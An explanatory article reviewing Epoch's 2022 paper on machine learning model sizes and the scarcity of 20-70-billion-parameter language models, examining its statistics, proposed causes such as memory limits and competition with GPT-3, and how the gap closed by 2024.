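# Epoch's 2022 paper "Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" and how its projections held up

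## What the paper measured and what it found

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, published in July 2022, examines how the size of machine learning models has changed since the 1950s. Its authors are Pablo Villalobos, Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho and Marius Hobbhahn of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that studies trends in AI and tries to forecast them. They looked at 238 notable systems and found that model size grew slowly until about 2018 and roughly ten times faster afterwards. They also found that from 2020 on, many language models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and many had more than 70 billion, but very few fell in between. They called this scarcity the parameter gap.

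A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and model size is the count of these numbers. Forecasters in 2022 could track model size because developers usually published it or described the architecture well enough for an outsider to work it out. Research on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's error to its size, training data and computing budget, had also tied size to performance, so a forecast of model size was also a rough forecast of capability. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later recalled in *Scaling AI Cost and Performance of AI at the Leading Edge* that models with a trillion parameters had seemed close. They came to regard parameter counts as a poor way to compare models and prefer training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

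Parameter counts can mislead because models differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token (a word or part of a word). A dense model, such as OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, uses all of them, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its parts. Google's GLaM reached 1.2 trillion parameters this way, so comparing it with GPT-3 by size alone makes it look stronger than it is. Sevilla received this criticism early, in the comments on *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, a post asking for help collecting the data. One reader called MoE parameters "much weaker" than dense ones and suggested plotting arithmetic operations instead.

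### The scaling laws

The belief that size drives performance owed much to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. With enough data, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters N, with an exponent of about 0.076. Doubling N therefore multiplied the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a small improvement that held at every scale they tried.

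Their paper also has the standard rule for the cost of training. To process one token, a dense model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6N per token. For D training tokens, the training compute is

C = 6ND,

measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI still uses the formula in its database of models. For Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, it gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9% above the 7.7 × 10^23 that the chips' running time implies.

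The formula doesn't determine how to divide a given C between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be a little over five times larger and trained on not quite twice as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links the development of models as large as GPT-3 to this recommendation. Developers followed it closely. GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were all trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on slightly fewer.

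In March 2022, four months before Epoch's paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned Kaplan and colleagues' recipe. It used more than 400 training runs and three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split between model size and data, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The exponents for N were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which implies that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training, which developers lower on a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using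 the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

The second rule of thumb, D = 20N, comes from Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. Substituting it into the formula for compute gives C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, that is about 69 billion parameters.

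The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than some of the work behind it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting procedure in the third of Hoffmann's methods had stopped too early. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 whichever count is used.

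Epoch was measuring model sizes as the case for ever larger models weakened. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters, a range where Epoch found almost no models. By 2023 the leading models had begun to get smaller, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

### The dataset

The data grew out of a smaller collection, Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón wrote in June 2021. It covers 139 systems going back to 1952. They judged by eye that model size had doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until somewhere between 2016 and 2018, and that language models then began doubling in size every four to eight months. They saw no jump in 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took off, and read this as a sign that deep learning had continued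 an existing trend until it overtook rival methods. They described both findings as weakly supported. They had chosen systems partly by what they found interesting, favored academic papers in English, and tended to include large models, whose developers advertised the parameter count.

The 2022 paper covers 238 systems. The summary on Epoch's website gives the total as 237, but the groups in its table add up to 238. A system qualified if it was highly cited, was historically important, advanced the state of the art, or was in significant use. Epoch sorted the systems into language, vision, games and "other". When a publication presented several versions of a model, Epoch usually recorded only the largest.

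The sample covers models that attracted attention. Selecting for record-setting results favors large models, because size helped models set records in this period. Including only the largest version of each model also removes middle-sized versions, which matters a good deal for a claim that middle-sized models are missing. Also, 80% of the data points date from after 2010, so fewer than 50 systems represent the first six decades.

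### The growth rates

Villalobos and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of model size against publication date. The slope of each line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. The table shows the figures from the summary they posted alongside the paper. R² is the share of the variation in size that the line accounts for.

| Period and group | Systems | Growth in OOMs a year (interval) | Doubling time | R² |
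|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.1) | 39.7 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, as a single trend | 129 | 0.9 (0.9 to 1.0) | 4.0 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below the gap | 102 | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.5) | 8.0 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above the gap | 27 | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) | no clear trend | 0.00 |

Below the gap, model size grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year, so a starting size N₀ becomes N₀ × 10^(0.5t) after t years. It doubles when 10^(0.5t) = 2, which gives t = log₁₀ 2 / 0.5 ≈ 0.60 years, or 7.2 months. The table's doubling time of 8.0 months corresponds to a slope of about 0.45, which rounds to 0.5. At either slope, model size roughly triples each year.

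The paper's abstract puts the growth in model size from 2018 to 2022 at five orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the web summary puts it at four. The fitted line, at 0.9 OOMs a year, gives 3.6 over the four years. The sizes listed for the start and end of the period, 3 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^12 parameters, differ by 4.8 OOMs, which is close to the abstract's figure.

These regressions include all four domains, so some of the acceleration may reflect a change in the kinds of projects that were biggest. Before 2019, many of the most expensive experiments were game-playing systems, which have few parameters for the compute they use. DeepMind's AlphaZero was smaller than the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, although its training took almost five orders of magnitude more compute. When funding moved to language, the largest models would have jumped in size even if nothing had changed within either field.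 The earlier collection also pointed to a break within language models, so this shift is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

Epoch preferred two trends to one for the years after 2018. GPT-3, released in 2020, was an order of magnitude larger than any earlier language model, and the jump in size persisted. A single trend line would have to rise nearly tenfold a year to connect the smaller models with the new cluster of very large ones, although neither group grew that fast by itself. It would also pass through sizes at which hardly any notable models existed. With two lines, the smaller models grow steadily and the very large ones plateau. Epoch warned that this might be overfitting, since adding lines improves the fit even when the pattern it captures is accidental.

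Splitting the data lowers R², but this doesn't help in choosing whether to split, because each group covers a narrower range of sizes and so has less variation for a line to explain. A more serious problem is that the split sorts models by size, which is the quantity under study. A ceiling at 20 billion parameters removes the fastest growers from the lower group, and a floor at 70 billion keeps smaller models out of the upper one. Both tend to flatten the slopes. The plateau also rests on only 27 systems, and its interval runs from a 60% annual decline to nearly 60% annual growth, so the data are compatible with quite fast growth among the largest models.

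### The gap, and whether chance could produce it

Villalobos and colleagues credit Derek Jones with discovering the gap. He published *Growth in FLOPS used to train ML models* on 13 March 2022. The gap runs from 20 to 70 billion parameters, a factor of 3.5, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. Villalobos and colleagues report "very few" models in this range, but their own sample seems to have none strictly inside it, because the 102 systems below it and the 27 above it account for all 129 systems of the period.

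Chance alone can leave gaps in the distribution of model sizes. To test whether it could explain the observed gap, the paper used a null model with no special gap. In the null model, size grows by a constant factor each year (a log-linear trend), and individual systems depart from the trend with lognormal noise, meaning that the logarithms of their sizes are normally distributed around the trend line. The paper drew 10,000 artificial datasets from this model and found in each the widest gap in size between two groups of at least 10 points, a minimum that keeps a lone outlier from counting as a group. It then estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the observed one.

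For all systems together the probability was about 10^-5. For language models alone it was 0.02, and for the "other" domain 0.23.

The first of these figures, 10^-5, is more precise than 10,000 runs allow, because the smallest share above zero they can produce is one in 10,000. A smaller figure requires some extrapolation beyond the runs. If no artificial dataset matched the real gap, the runs alone would support an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which would still be strong evidence against the null model.

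It is less clear what a rejection of this null model means, because the model assumes one trend and "Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" reports a break in 2018. A single line fitted across a break leaves large errors, which inflate the noise and make wide gaps more common in the simulations. But it also puts too few points among the very largest sizes, which makes it harder for 10 of them to form an upper group. These effects oppose each other, and finding out which is stronger would require rerunning the test on a trend with a break. Pooling the fields is another weakness, because combining large models from one field with small ones from others can leave few models in the middle even when no single field has a gap. Most systems above the gap are language or multimodal models, while vision and game systems are much smaller.

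This last objection doesn't apply to the result for language models, which is the most relevant one because the parameter gap is a claim about language models. That result is far weaker than the headline one, perhaps partly because it uses fewer data points. A gap this wide would appear by chance in one dataset in fifty (p = 0.02), and a strict correction for running three tests raises that to 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Jones had also seen a gap before the paper tested for one. Searching each simulated dataset for its widest gap, wherever it falls, corrects for some of this hindsight, but not for the choice of 10 as the minimum group size.

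The dataset left out several models. Anthropic had described a 52-billion-parameter model in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the largest of a series that began at 13 million. Google's PaLM came in a 62-billion version as well as the 540-billion one. The Korean company Naver had trained a 39-billion version of its model HyperCLOVA. In *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) complained that thorough analyses of GPT-3 existed for 13 and 175 billion parameters "but none in between", and they deliberately built mid-sized models because these would be cheaper to use. Their remark predates Jones's post by six months. On the Korean tasks they tried, the 39-billion model scored between the smaller and larger versions, as the scaling laws would predict.

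The paper mentions these three models and defends its finding on two grounds. Its dataset covers notable systems and usually only the largest version of each, and it defines the gap as a scarcity of models, which a few exceptions don't refute. This defense works for HyperCLOVA and PaLM, whose larger versions are above the gap in the paper's appendix. It works less well for Anthropic's model, which had no larger version and could be excluded only as not notable. DeepMind's AlphaCode, which the paper doesn't mention, is even harder to dismiss. It was a prominent code-writing system of early 2022, and *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) puts its largest version at 41.1 billion parameters.

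Models in this range are still scarce even with a few such models included, but they weaken the test because it depends on the width of the gap. AlphaCode alone would shrink the widest gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters from 0.54 OOMs to 0.31, and the null model would produce a gap of that width much more often. It would have been more robust to count the models in the range and compare that count with what the trend predicts.

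A list with a different entry rule supports the looser claim. The *LLMs Tracker* (2023) from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, lists language models with at least 10 billion parameters, whether or not they met Epoch's criteria. It has 41 entries from May 2020 to June 2022. Eleven have 10 to 20 billion parameters, and 28 have 70 billion or more. The only two in between are Anthropic's model and PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

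## Why so few models had 20 to 70 billion parameters

Besides chance and missing data, Villalobos and colleagues considered five explanations for the parameter gap. Three involve a change at around this size that makes mid-sized models a poor choice. Developers may outgrow rented hardware, or a model may no longer fit in the memory of one machine during training or the memory of one chip when in use. The other two involve outside incentives: some developers had far more computing power than others, and GPT-3 prompted rival developers to build very large models. The team compared the hardware used for each model and questioned people who had built some of the models, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research collective that releases open models; Stephen Roller of Meta; and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on GPT-3.

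### Purpose-built machines

Jones attributed the gap to how developers paid for compute. He sorted 106 models into three periods of machine learning history. In the do-it-yourself period (18 models), researchers used a desktop machine, a university computer or a cluster they had built themselves. In the cloud period (74 models), anyone with a credit card could rent large amounts of compute. Jones saw a jump in compute around 2008, two years after Amazon launched its cloud service. In the bespoke period (14 models), some budgets had grown so large that building a supercomputer cost less than renting. He estimated that building one cost about £100 million, plus £10 million a year for electricity. He assumed that these machines also had enough memory for more parameters, so a developer who moved to one could go straight to a much larger model.

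BLOOM fits this account. The open research collaboration BigScience trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Some of the large Chinese models also ran on supercomputers. But Villalobos and colleagues objected that most models on both sides of the gap ran on Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's TPUs, both of which cloud companies rented out. Google used 1,024 third-generation TPUs both for the chatbot model LaMDA, above the gap, and for the speech recognition system BigSSL, below it.

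The type of chip doesn't show whether a model was trained on a supercomputer, because a supercomputer can contain the same chips as a cloud data center. The supercomputer Jean Zay, for example, has Nvidia A100s. Villalobos and colleagues also missed at least one supercomputer. Their list of models above the gap includes a trillion-parameter model from Nvidia. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues ran that model on the supercomputer Selene, although only to test training speed (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

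A more basic problem is that Jones's argument is partly circular. He used the gap to identify which models came from purpose-built machines, so the gap can't also be evidence that those machines caused it.

### Memory for training

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes for the usual setup, which does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and adjusts the parameters with a method called Adam. Each parameter needs:

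- 2 bytes for its value as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust it
- 4 bytes for a more precise, 32-bit copy of its value
- 4 bytes for a running average of its past gradients
- 4 bytes for a running estimate of how much those gradients vary

Training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. A model with 20 billion parameters therefore needs 320 GB. A typical server at the time held eight chips, and eight A100s with 40 GB each have exactly 320 GB.

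In practice the limit was less exact. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, which can take tens of gigabytes in a large model. In *ZeRO-Infinity*, Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021) counted 20 bytes per parameter because they included a 32-bit copy of the gradient, which lowers the limit to 16 billion. But Nvidia also sold an A100 with 80 GB, which doubles the memory of a server. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that splitting a model within one such server works well up to about 20 billion parameters.

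To train a larger model, a developer has to split it across servers. Tensor parallelism divides the work within each layer among several chips, which have to exchange results at every layer. The exchange is fast inside a server but slow between servers, where the links carry less data. In the cluster that *ZeRO-Infinity* describes, the links between servers carry 60 to 100 GB a second, compared with 150 to 300 inside a server. When the *ZeRO* team split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

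Pipeline parallelism gives each server its own group of layers, so servers exchange data only where one group ends and the next begins. But servers sit idle at the start and end of each batch. If there are p groups and the batch is cut into m pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful computing time. With four groups and 32 pieces, for example, idling would add about 9% to the computing time.

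Getting all this to work takes engineers who can rewrite the training code. Villalobos and colleagues treated this work as a fixed cost that a project pays once, when it passes about 20 billion parameters. If the fixed cost is F and each further billion parameters costs c, a model with N billion parameters costs c + F/N per billion. This average falls as the model grows past the threshold, so a developer who has paid F has a reason to build a much larger model.

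The weak point is the size of F. By April 2021, Narayanan and colleagues had combined the two methods, using tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline parallelism between servers. An 18.4-billion-parameter model on one server ran at 43% of peak speed, a 39.1-billion model on two servers at 44%, and a 76.1-billion model on four at 45%. So crossing the threshold no longer slowed training down, and because they published their code, other teams could avoid much of the engineering. Larger models ran only slightly more efficiently, reaching 52% at a trillion parameters.

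Developers could also get around the memory limit. Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model, each working on different data, and the *ZeRO* method splits one set of Adam's 12 bytes per parameter across the copies. EleutherAI used it to train GPT-NeoX-20B on twelve servers, each with eight 40 GB chips and one copy of the model (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*). Each server therefore needed 1 byte per parameter for its share of Adam's data and 4 for the 16-bit value and gradient, or about 100 GB of its 320 GB, before activations. By this count, a 40-billion-parameter model would also have fitted.

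Another way around the limit is to move data into a server's ordinary memory or onto its disks. *ZeRO-Infinity* reported training at 40% of peak speed on 512 chips this way, although Villalobos and colleagues believed that the method slowed training a lot.

None of the practitioners who answered Epoch's questions named the training threshold as a major factor in their decisions. Villalobos and colleagues remained confident that the threshold existed and imposed a cost, but they couldn't tell whether the cost was high enough to produce the gap. If the cost is fixed, a team that has already paid for the engineering to train a large model can add mid-sized ones cheaply. Meta may have benefited from this when it trained models with 30 and 66 billion parameters as well as OPT-175B (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*). Epoch usually recorded only the largest version of a model, so most mid-sized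 versions like these would not appear in its data.

### Memory for running the model

A trained model needs only its parameters, stored as 16-bit values of 2 bytes each. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 GB and fits on one chip, while one with 40 billion takes up 80 GB, which fills even the larger A100 and leaves no memory for the calculation. A developer who wants people to run the model on a single chip therefore has a good reason to stop at about 20 billion.

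EleutherAI gave Epoch this reason for the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. Black and colleagues wrote that the cheapest way to run the model was on one A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory, or two RTX 3090 Ti gaming cards with 24 GB each. Companies could have had a similar motive, since running models can cost more than training them. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that running trained models, known as inference, accounts for about 90% of machine learning compute.

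Epoch still doubted that inference mattered much to most developers. Splitting a model across chips is easier for inference than for training, because data only flows forward through the layers and a pipeline can keep every chip busy. Papers of the period often described training hardware in detail but rarely mentioned inference hardware. Two other projects that wanted to widen access to large models accepted the need for many chips. OPT-175B ran on 16 of them, and BLOOM's parameters alone take up 352 GB. BigScience, which developed BLOOM, considered inference only after settling on a rough size. It then preferred one of its candidate designs partly because a model with fewer layers responds faster.

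The single-chip limit is therefore a good explanation of why EleutherAI stopped where it did, but it is less convincing for companies such as Google, which could easily run a 40-billion-parameter model on two or three chips.

### Unequal access to compute

If developers train all their models on a similar amount of data per parameter, their compute determines how large a model they can build. Rich companies would then build very large models, and everyone else would build small ones.

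EleutherAI shows how tight the constraint could be. It relied on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, and EleutherAI (2022) reported months of delays because of the chip shortage. Narayanan and colleagues give a formula for the length of a training run:

time ≈ 8TP / (nX),

where T is the number of tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of chips and X the operations each chip performs per second. (The factor is 8 instead of the usual 6 because they save memory by repeating part of the calculation.) GPT-NeoX-20B trained on about 472 billion tokens, using 96 chips at 117 trillion operations a second, which gives 78 days. At the same speed, a 40-billion-parameter model would have taken about five months, and one the size of GPT-3 nearly two years.

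Villalobos and colleagues concluded that unequal access might keep poorer groups below the gap but couldn't explain why richer groups built so few models in it. A company that can afford to train a model with 280 billion parameters can also afford one with 40 billion, and large companies did build plenty of small models, including Microsoft's DeepNet, DeepMind's Retro-7B and Google's BigSSL.

How rich developers spent their compute explains more of the gap than how much they had. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the training budgets of seven models with more than 100 billion parameters. Four of them, GPT-3, Jurassic-1, LaMDA and the Chinese company Inspur's Yuan 1.0, used between 2.6 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of thumb from Chinchilla, the best size for such a budget is 47 to 54 billion parameters, in the middle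 of the gap. Their developers instead built models with 137 to 245 billion parameters and trained them on correspondingly less text.

Le Scao and colleagues also explain how BigScience arrived at 176 billion parameters. The project had about 23% more compute on the Jean Zay supercomputer than GPT-3 had used. Under the team's own scaling law, which resembled that of Kaplan and colleagues, the optimal use of that compute was 392 billion parameters and 165 billion tokens. They wanted at least 300 billion tokens, so that the model would see enough text in less common languages, and therefore reduced the size to between 160 and 200 billion parameters. Under Chinchilla's scaling law, which appeared while they were working, the optimum would have been 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, but they doubted that they could have found enough good multilingual text. This model's size was set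 by a compute budget and a scaling law, and the memory thresholds played little part.

### Competition with GPT-3

Before GPT-3, the largest language models had grown in smaller steps. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists their sizes as 100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was about ten times larger than the last of these. OpenAI's GPT-3 series has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

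GPT-3 also showed that making a model larger reliably made it better. To set a new record in generating text, developers now had to build a model at least as large or find a better method. Those who weren't trying to beat GPT-3 could work on other tasks, for which a much smaller model was enough. A 40-billion-parameter model was therefore too small to compete and larger than most other projects needed.

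As evidence, Villalobos and colleagues listed language models on each side of the gap and said why each was notable. The counts below come from grouping their entries.

| What made the model notable | Above the gap | Below the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Record in generating English, Chinese or Korean text | 10 | 1 |
| Record in language understanding, speech recognition or code | 0 | 5 |
| Record in understanding images and text together | 1 | 0 |
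| Dialogue | 1 | 2 |
| Arabic text generation | 0 | 1 |
| New algorithm or training method | 0 | 4 |
| Scaling, or efficiency and wider access | 2 | 0 |
| Produced by a research collective | 0 | 2 |

Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which came out before GPT-3, is the only model below the gap that set a record in text generation. The contrast with models above the gap is large, although Villalobos and colleagues based these labels on quick readings of the abstracts.

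The table lists OPT-175B under efficiency and wider access, but its size was also based on GPT-3's. Zhang and colleagues set out to match the sizes and performance of the GPT-3 models, and their largest model has the same number of layers and width as OpenAI's. They also copied most of the training settings, partly to reduce the risk of a failed run. GPT-3 had no 20-billion-parameter version, so EleutherAI had to estimate a learning rate for its model of that size from GPT-3's settings at 13 and 175 billion. Developers therefore took somewhat less risk if they built at one of GPT-3's sizes, whether or not they wanted to beat it.

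The gap may partly reflect Epoch's rules for including models. A 40-billion-parameter text generator that performed worse than GPT-3 couldn't have qualified as notable by setting a record, so there could be a gap among notable models even if developers were building plenty of mid-sized ones. The rules probably don't explain the whole gap, since the Special Competitive Studies Project's broader list also has few models in the range.

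Villalobos and colleagues also objected that if a large jump in size creates a gap, earlier jumps should have done so too. Word2Vec, a system from the early 2010s that represents words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times larger than the language models before it, and no gap followed. They suggested that 2020 might have been different because developers knew from scaling laws that size mattered, and because the jump to GPT-3 brought a large rise in training costs.

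Word2Vec is a weak counterexample. The same paper treats the largest Word2Vec model as an outlier in the growth trends because it works differently from most other systems. It was large because it stored numbers for a great many words, and a rival model didn't need to be as large to compete with it.

### The ranking, and when the gap should close

Villalobos and colleagues considered competition with GPT-3 the best-supported explanation, but had little confidence that it could explain the whole gap. They couldn't rule out the two memory limits and thought that several causes had probably combined, but they didn't estimate how much each contributed.

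The explanations differ in what would have to change for the gap to close. If server memory was the obstacle, the threshold should rise with each generation of chips. Moving from 40 GB to 80 GB chips raises it from 20 to 40 billion parameters, and better shared software would make it easier to cross. The limit for inference should rise as chips gain memory or as developers learn to store each parameter in fewer bytes. At 1 byte each, 40 billion parameters fit in 40 GB. If money or access to purpose-built machines was the obstacle, falling prices should let poorer developers gradually train larger models. In all these cases, the gap would fill mainly from below.

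Competition with GPT-3 would keep the 20 to 70 billion parameter range empty only until a mid-sized model could outperform the largest ones. That could happen quickly, and the leading companies would be the first to build models in that range, scaling down from larger ones.

The gap had already begun to narrow by the time the paper appeared. It started at a full order of magnitude, between Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters and GPT-3's 175 billion. Google's FLAN, with 137 billion, reduced it to 0.91 orders of magnitude in 2021, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion, and GPT-NeoX-20B reduced it to 0.54 in early 2022. The drop in the upper edge from 175 to 70 billion accounts for 0.40 of that change, and the rise in the lower edge for only 0.07. Very few models are involved, but Chinchilla, which narrowed the gap most, had outperformed a model four times its size.

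## How the gap closed and what that says about its causes

Villalobos and colleagues thought the parameter gap would probably disappear "within the next couple of years", or by about July 2024. They expected models in other fields to grow as large as language models, hardware and prices to change, and developers to train models for a wider range of purposes. The gap did close in that time, but language models closed it, with little contribution from other fields.

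### The models that filled the gap

The gap had already narrowed to 0.54 orders of magnitude by the time the paper appeared on Epoch's website. Meta's translation model NLLB is dated one day later, 6 July 2022, in an Epoch AI list of mostly open models. NLLB has 55 billion parameters, which would cut the widest range with no models to 0.44 orders of magnitude. However, it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 3.7 billion of those parameters for each token.

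Dense models followed in 2023. Meta released LLaMA in February, the largest version having 65 billion parameters, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B in March. The widest empty stretch between 20 and 70 billion parameters was then 0.30 orders of magnitude. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, reduced it to 0.23 in November, and Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, reduced it to 0.13 in June 2024, a few days before the two years were up.

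A few models in the range wouldn't end the scarcity, so their number matters too. Epoch AI also published a list of models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. Together the two lists contain one model strictly between 20 and 70 billion parameters from 2022, four from 2023, six from 2024, and sixteen from 2025 up to early August.

These are minimum counts, and they probably exaggerate the growth. The gaming-card list begins in August 2023, and five of the sixteen models from 2025 are versions of one 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Neither list follows the 2022 practice of recording only the largest model in a publication. That practice would exclude Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which also has a 72-billion-parameter version. It might also exclude Falcon-40B, which was the largest Falcon for six months but shares a paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language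 Models* (2023), with a 180-billion-parameter version. LLaMA-65B, Yi-34B and Gemma 2 27B would remain.

Developers have kept building models at the lower end of the range. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which quotes developers' own reports, lists Gemma 3 27B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B, both from early 2025. For 2026, the independent *Models Table* includes LG's EXAONE 4.5 (33 billion), Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and Poolside's Laguna XS.2 (33 billion). The largest version of Google's Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters.

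The upper part of the range is emptier. From January 2024 to July 2025, Epoch AI's list of open models has five with 70 to 73 billion parameters and three with 32 or 33 billion, but none in between. This empty stretch spans 0.33 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the one that remained after Falcon-40B. The list is short, so this may be chance.

These figures all count total parameters. Counting only active parameters would put Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B outside the range, because it uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Several much larger MoE models would fall within the range, including DeepSeek-V3 with 37 billion active parameters and Kimi K2 with 32 billion.

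### Changes to Epoch's database

Repeating the 2022 count on Epoch's current database would not give a like-for-like comparison. The database now has 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, compared with 238 in the paper. Most of the additions don't count as notable, since only 1,128 models in the database meet at least one criterion for notability. Parameter counts are available for 2,377.

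The criteria for inclusion in the database have also changed. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000, up from 1,000 in 2022, although Epoch AI's *AI models*, the main page of the database, still gives the old figure. A model can now also qualify if its training cost exceeds $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. A mid-sized text generator that sets no record can therefore now be included if it cost enough to train.

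The first models to fill the gap probably wouldn't have qualified as notable on training cost. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2-70B cost $1.1 million to train, using about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same price per operation, LLaMA-65B would have cost about $750,000 and Falcon-40B about $330,000, so they would need citations, users or results to count as notable. Qwen2.5-32B used more than four times as much compute as Llama 2-70B and would have cost well over $1 million. A count based on the new rules could therefore show more mid-sized models in later years partly because developers were spending more on each one.

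Epoch has also relaxed its rule about versions of the same model. It still prefers to include one model per family, which is now the one that used the most compute, but it also includes others that are notable in their own right.

### Smaller models kept competing

Villalobos and colleagues also expected that after a sudden jump in size such as GPT-3's, smaller notable models would stop competing on the same tasks, "at least in domains with robust scaling laws". They thought developers with less money would give up and well-funded ones would spend more to keep up.

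Language modeling had the best-studied scaling laws of any field, and researchers kept building smaller models in it. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers reported that their 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3, which is more than 13 times larger. They described their 65-billion-parameter model as competitive with Chinchilla and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. But *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) notes that LLaMA did worse than Chinchilla and PaLM on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

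This part of the projection was doubtful even when it appeared. Chinchilla had beaten much larger models about three months earlier. Villalobos and colleagues cited it as an example of competing with GPT-3 through a better method instead of greater size, but they didn't account for that exception in their projection.

In a widely repeated comparison from Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025), the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure is wrong, or at least incomplete, because Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Starting from Chinchilla, the size fell by a factor of 18 instead of 142, which is still a large drop in two years.

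Other tests show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2 27B scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, in June 2024. The version of GPT-4 from a year earlier scored 31%. Epoch AI lists that model at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. In July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B reached 74%, one point below OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Epoch AI concluded that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any size from six to twelve months earlier. It also noted that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

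Small models were still behind in 2026. The essay *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* asks when a model that runs on an ordinary laptop will match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The projection was therefore partly right if competing means holding the overall record. But smaller models were still given the same tests as larger ones and still overtook them within about a year.

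The part about poorer developers held up better than the part about small models. According to the AI Index, companies produced 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, so the share from universities and other groups fell. But small models continued to appear, because Meta, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba built many of the best ones. University researchers often started from these models. For example, a team including researchers from Stanford and the University of Washington trained s1-32B from one of Alibaba's models.

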